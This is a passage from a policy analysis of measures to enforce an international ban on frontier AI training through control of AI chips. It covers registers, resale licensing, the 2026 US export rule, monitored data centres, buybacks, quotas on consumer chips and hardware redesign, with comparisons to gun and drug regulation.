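A serial number on a label is easy to copy, but a chip with a built-in secret key can prove its identity to an inspector on site, even if the machine is offline. For older chips, inspectors could seal the servers and install cameras. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites.

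Owners would have to supply most of the staff time. Large companies already keep inventories of equipment this expensive, so the extra work for them should be modest.

A register can't include chips that nobody declared, and it quickly becomes unreliable if nobody checks it. If 1,000 H100s disappeared just after a quarterly update, they could complete seven prohibited training runs before the next update.

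A law can easily get this detail wrong. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the American anti-smuggling bill, in the version a House committee passed in March, allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random. An owner who knew when inspectors were coming could move the chips beforehand. The bill also gives officials up to a year to require any security mechanism.

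Congress may soon act on the bill, which Newsroom America lists among three chip-security measures that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed stricter controls on chip sales to China.

### Licensing resale

Plan A would require owners to get government permission before reselling AI chips. The MIRI draft is less strict about small numbers of chips outside registered groups. It asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but does not require them to register every such chip. Scher and colleagues expect few chips to remain outside these groups once governments have catalogued the larger ones.

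Exempting small sales from licensing seems too relaxed. In Rahman's study of distributed training, an evader with 544 H100-equivalents at 34 small sites exceeded the draft's limit several times over. Someone could buy that many in 34 separate lots. If every sale needed a licence, investigators could look for buyers who share an owner, address or source of money. Honest buyers and sellers would pay a fee and wait a little longer. An evader could still use front companies or unreported private sales.

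American rules on home-assembled guns give some idea of what licensing sales can achieve. Federal law requires manufacturers to put a serial number on a gun's frame or receiver, the part that holds the others together. Companies avoided this by selling kits with nearly finished frames, which people could buy without a background check and complete at home. In 2022, the federal firearms agency extended the rules to kits that a buyer could readily finish, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 2025. The rule did not make people mark guns they had already built for themselves.

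The agency counts the suspected home-made guns that police recover and send for tracing.

| Year | Suspected home-made guns |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 |
| 2021 | 19,273 |
| 2022 | 25,785 |
| 2023 | 27,490 |

The yearly increase fell from 34 percent in 2022 to 7 percent in 2023, the first full year of the new rule. The rule may have helped, but the figures also depend on how often police report such guns. Thousands of untraceable guns were still in circulation. Of those that police recovered between 2016 and 2021, the agency had traced fewer than 1 percent to a buyer. Licensing chip resale would probably have the same weakness, slowing the growth of the hidden stock but revealing little about chips that had already disappeared.

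Controlling the essential parts should work better for chips than for guns. A hobbyist can finish a gun frame with a drill or print one in plastic, but nobody can make an H100's processor or memory at home. It would be harder to measure whether the controls were working, though, because guns turn up at crime scenes and a hidden chip may never be found.

### The American export rule of January 2026

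The United States already applies several of these controls to exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider sales to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming that they should refuse. It covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. To qualify, an exporter must meet conditions that include the following:

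- The buyer must have procedures for checking who uses the chips, including customers who rent them over the internet. The exporter must give the government a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
- An independent American laboratory must confirm the speed and memory of the chips in every shipment. It can test a sample that it chooses itself.
- The exporter must describe the physical security at the buyer's site.
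- Exports of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of the computing power that the company has sold to American customers in the same product.
- A cloud company that uses the chips can't pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.

The Bureau expected about 100 more applications a year and less than 30 hours of extra work in total on the application forms. This estimate excludes larger expenses, such as laboratory tests and customer checks. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), foreign-made chips entering the United States for testing would presumably also incur a 25 percent tariff.

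Scott Alexander cites this rule in Astral Codex Ten as evidence that governments can adopt such controls without creating a surveillance state. The rule shows that officials can run customer checks and product tests, but it is narrower than Alexander's description of a requirement to submit all chips to a laboratory. The rule doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States, and the laboratory tests a chip's capabilities without monitoring how the buyer uses it.

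The early record also suggests that applications are easier to approve than to check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that officials approved more than 879,000. The committee said some of Nvidia's proposed intermediaries might be fronts for smuggling. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that officials cleared a Beijing company with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted firm.

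Few of these chips seem to have reached mainland China so far. In July, an American official told Congress that only a very small quantity had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). There is therefore little evidence yet about whether buyers obey the conditions after delivery.

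Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect the export rule's conditions to be hard to enforce once chips are in China. Buyers can redirect the chips after import, and shell companies can hide who benefits. A ban that China had joined would at least let foreign inspectors visit the sites, which the export rule does not provide for.

### Moving chips into monitored centres

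Registered chips are easier to check if they are in fewer places. The MIRI draft would let large data centres stay where they are, under private ownership, as long as they accepted monitoring. Owners of smaller groups of chips above the registration limit might have to move them into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

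This would mainly help with sites of a few dozen to a few thousand chips, which are difficult to find from outside and too numerous to inspect continuously. Somebody would have to pay for the new space. If a million H100-equivalents had to move, and each needed 1.6 kilowatts including cooling:

- 1 million × 1.6 kilowatts = 1,600 megawatts
- 1,600 megawatts × $10 million, a typical building cost per megawatt = $16 billion

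The draft's 120-day deadline is far too short to build that much capacity, so many chips would have to be switched off and sealed until it was built. In the United States, the government would also owe compensation if it took private property for this purpose.

Hospitals and armed forces that keep machines offline to protect secrets would be reluctant to hand those machines to a shared centre. A hospital could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents under the registration limit, but an army might want many more.

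Moving chips together also creates a new risk, because a government that decided to break the agreement would already have thousands of chips connected and ready for a large training run. Scher and colleagues argue that other countries could watch and disable such sites more easily, but this helps only if those countries are willing to act in time.

### Paying owners to give up chips

The MIRI draft lets people keep small groups of chips, even though a single site with 16 H100-equivalents could reach the draft's training limit in about two years. Under a stricter ban, governments could buy those chips. A million H100-equivalents at $25,000 each would cost $25 billion. Governments could afford that, but it is much less certain that the owners would hand over their chips.

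New Zealand tried something similar with guns after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. Parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons, and police paid owners up to 95 percent of a gun's price when new. Owners gave up around 60,000 banned guns for roughly NZ$120 million. Administration cost up to another NZ$35 million, about twice the original estimate.

Nobody knows what share of the banned guns that was. Estimates of the number in the country ranged from about 55,000 to more than 170,000, so owners might have surrendered nearly all of them or only about a third. Police had individual records for a few tightly controlled categories, including military-style semi-automatics, and could contact those owners, but they had no such records for most of the other banned guns.

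A chip buyback would start with better information, because manufacturers know how many AI chips they have sold and usually to whom. The buyback should therefore come after the register, so that officials know which owners haven't responded.

The incentives would be worse than in New Zealand's gun buyback, however. Most gun owners there were law-abiding people who could no longer legally use the banned guns. A banned AI chip could become more valuable, because people evading the ban would have few other sources. If the government paid the old market price, careful owners would probably sell to it, but some others would look for a better offer. Raising the price would help, but it would also reward anyone who smuggled chips into the country to sell to the government.

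### Limiting consumer chips

None of these measures covers the gaming cards, laptops and phones that together have more than half as much theoretical computing power as the world's AI chips. Plan A would not restrict them at first. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, governments could limit production with tradable quotas, have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI, or do both. If they did both, the quotas would apply only to the old designs.

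With tradable quotas, also called cap-and-trade, a regulator decides how much computing power all manufacturers together may sell in a year and issues permits for that amount. A company that wants to sell more must buy permits from one that needs fewer. Suppose the market price settled at $500 per H100-equivalent:

| Device | H100-equivalents | Cost of permit |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 0.002 | $1 |
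| Ordinary laptop | 0.005 | $2.50 |
| Console | 0.015 | $8 |
| Average gaming card | 0.05 | $25 |
| Top gaming card | 0.2 | $100 |

Manufacturers would pass most of this cost on to buyers. Buyers of the most powerful cards would pay far more than phone buyers, which is sensible if the aim is to limit hardware that could train AI.

The real price would depend on how far demand exceeded the cap, and could be very high. Plan A also uses tradable permits for robots and AI chips. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a passage in which the United States has caps of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents of AI chips in 2032, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

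A quota on total production wouldn't stop one buyer from acquiring a large share of it. Someone could still buy 10,000 gaming cards if they paid for the permits, so regulators would also need to watch bulk purchases. The quota also wouldn't affect devices that people already own, many of which would stay in use for years.

Better algorithms could also make the trigger come too late. In a rough calculation, 1.8-fold a year is the fastest algorithmic improvement consistent with Plan A's decade. Even at that rate, the same devices would become twice as useful for training in about 14 months, so a limit based only on hardware would need regular tightening.

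### Could a chip be made unable to train AI?

A chip that can run modern games but cannot train AI at all is probably impossible. Graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplications and additions, and a general-purpose chip can do these for any program. If manufacturers removed the special circuits that speed up AI, Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, could still train AI at about half its current speed. At the precision that training usually needs, the card performs about 210 trillion 16-bit operations per second in its AI circuits and about 105 trillion in its ordinary graphics circuits. Removing the AI circuits would also make games worse, because many now use small AI models to sharpen the picture.

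Restricting AI calculations to low precision would not be enough either. It would hinder training more than running finished models, but DeepSeek did much of DeepSeek-V3's training with 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia has since trained a model with 4-bit numbers.

Cards could also be designed to detect forbidden work and slow it down. Nvidia tried this in 2021, when miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up its gaming cards. The RTX 3060 detected Ethereum mining and halved its speed. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards. AI training would be harder to detect than Ethereum mining, which was a single calculation that changed very little, because training takes many forms and developers could keep altering it to avoid detection.

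Limits on memory and communication look more promising. A card with 16 GB of memory can train a model with only about a billion parameters on its own. To train much larger models, many cards have to exchange data. O'Gara and colleagues discuss hardware that limits how many AI chips can connect to each other. A simpler version might work for gaming cards, which receive a lot of data but usually send out little except the picture. If their circuits strictly limited other outgoing data, thousands of cards in one building would be much less useful for training.

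Even this would need exceptions or hinder some users, because some laptops send every picture back through the main processor, and scientists and film studios need to get large results out of their cards. Evaders could also work within a generous limit by compressing their data, as the contributors to Pluralis-8B did.

A redesign could therefore make consumer chips considerably worse at large training runs, but people could still use them to fine-tune small models at home. New designs take years to reach the shops, so manufacturers would have to start redesigning well before production doubled.

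### How heavy is the burden?

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares Plan A's rules for AI chips to American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people who don't make or use such medicines never notice the rules. Alexander expects chip controls to be easier because there are fewer factories and larger companies own them.

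Alexander guesses that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance, and might raise AI chip prices by a few percent. Alexander first estimated a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, while a chip expert suggested from the 20th to the 95th. Alexander also concedes that the medicine rules cause missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages.

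The comparison is fair on cost but less reassuring on effectiveness. American drug companies had to report their shipments of opioid painkillers to the government, yet they distributed about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012, during an addiction epidemic. The government had the records but failed to act on them in time, and a chip register could fail in the same way.

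Some critics doubt that any rule can separate dangerous computing from ordinary computing without intruding on many people. AI chips and home computers do the same kinds of calculation, so companies would design chips just below any limit, and regulators would respond by extending the limit to more chips. The United States similarly tightened its export controls in 2023 after Nvidia designed chips just under the first limits.

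Renting raises a similar problem. Tang and Tran report that if users could split a large job across ten clusters, regulators might have to set their monitoring threshold ten times lower. Cloud companies would then have to compare many customers' accounts and payments, including those of law-abiding researchers and small businesses. Some experts in the same discussions replied that ordinary work uses so little computing power that a well-chosen threshold would still exempt most people.

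Supporters of chip controls can also reply that the law often draws somewhat arbitrary lines, and that today's AI chips are easy to recognise by their price and their large, fast memory. This is a good answer for now. It would become weaker if chips kept improving. Alexander says that the price of computing power falls by 30 percent a year. At that rate, the 16 H100-equivalents that cost about $500,000 in 2025 would cost:

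- $500,000 × 0.7^10 = about $14,000 in 2035

An enthusiast could afford that, and a single H100-equivalent would cost less than $900. A limit that affects almost no individuals today could cover many home workstations within ten years. Raising the limit would protect their owners but also let evaders have more hardware. Halting the development of better chips would slow this change but disadvantage everyone who wants a faster computer.

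Other critics object to any restriction on a machine in their own home, however few people it affects. They don't want a manufacturer or government to decide what their computer can run, and they fear that people will have to rent all serious computing power from a few large companies. Alexander replies that nobody would take away existing laptops or phones, and that buyers might face only a temporary tax on new ones. His reply addresses the fear of confiscation, but not the objection to owning a deliberately restricted computer. Scher and colleagues share some of this discomfort, and would restrict AI research partly to avoid having to monitor home computers.
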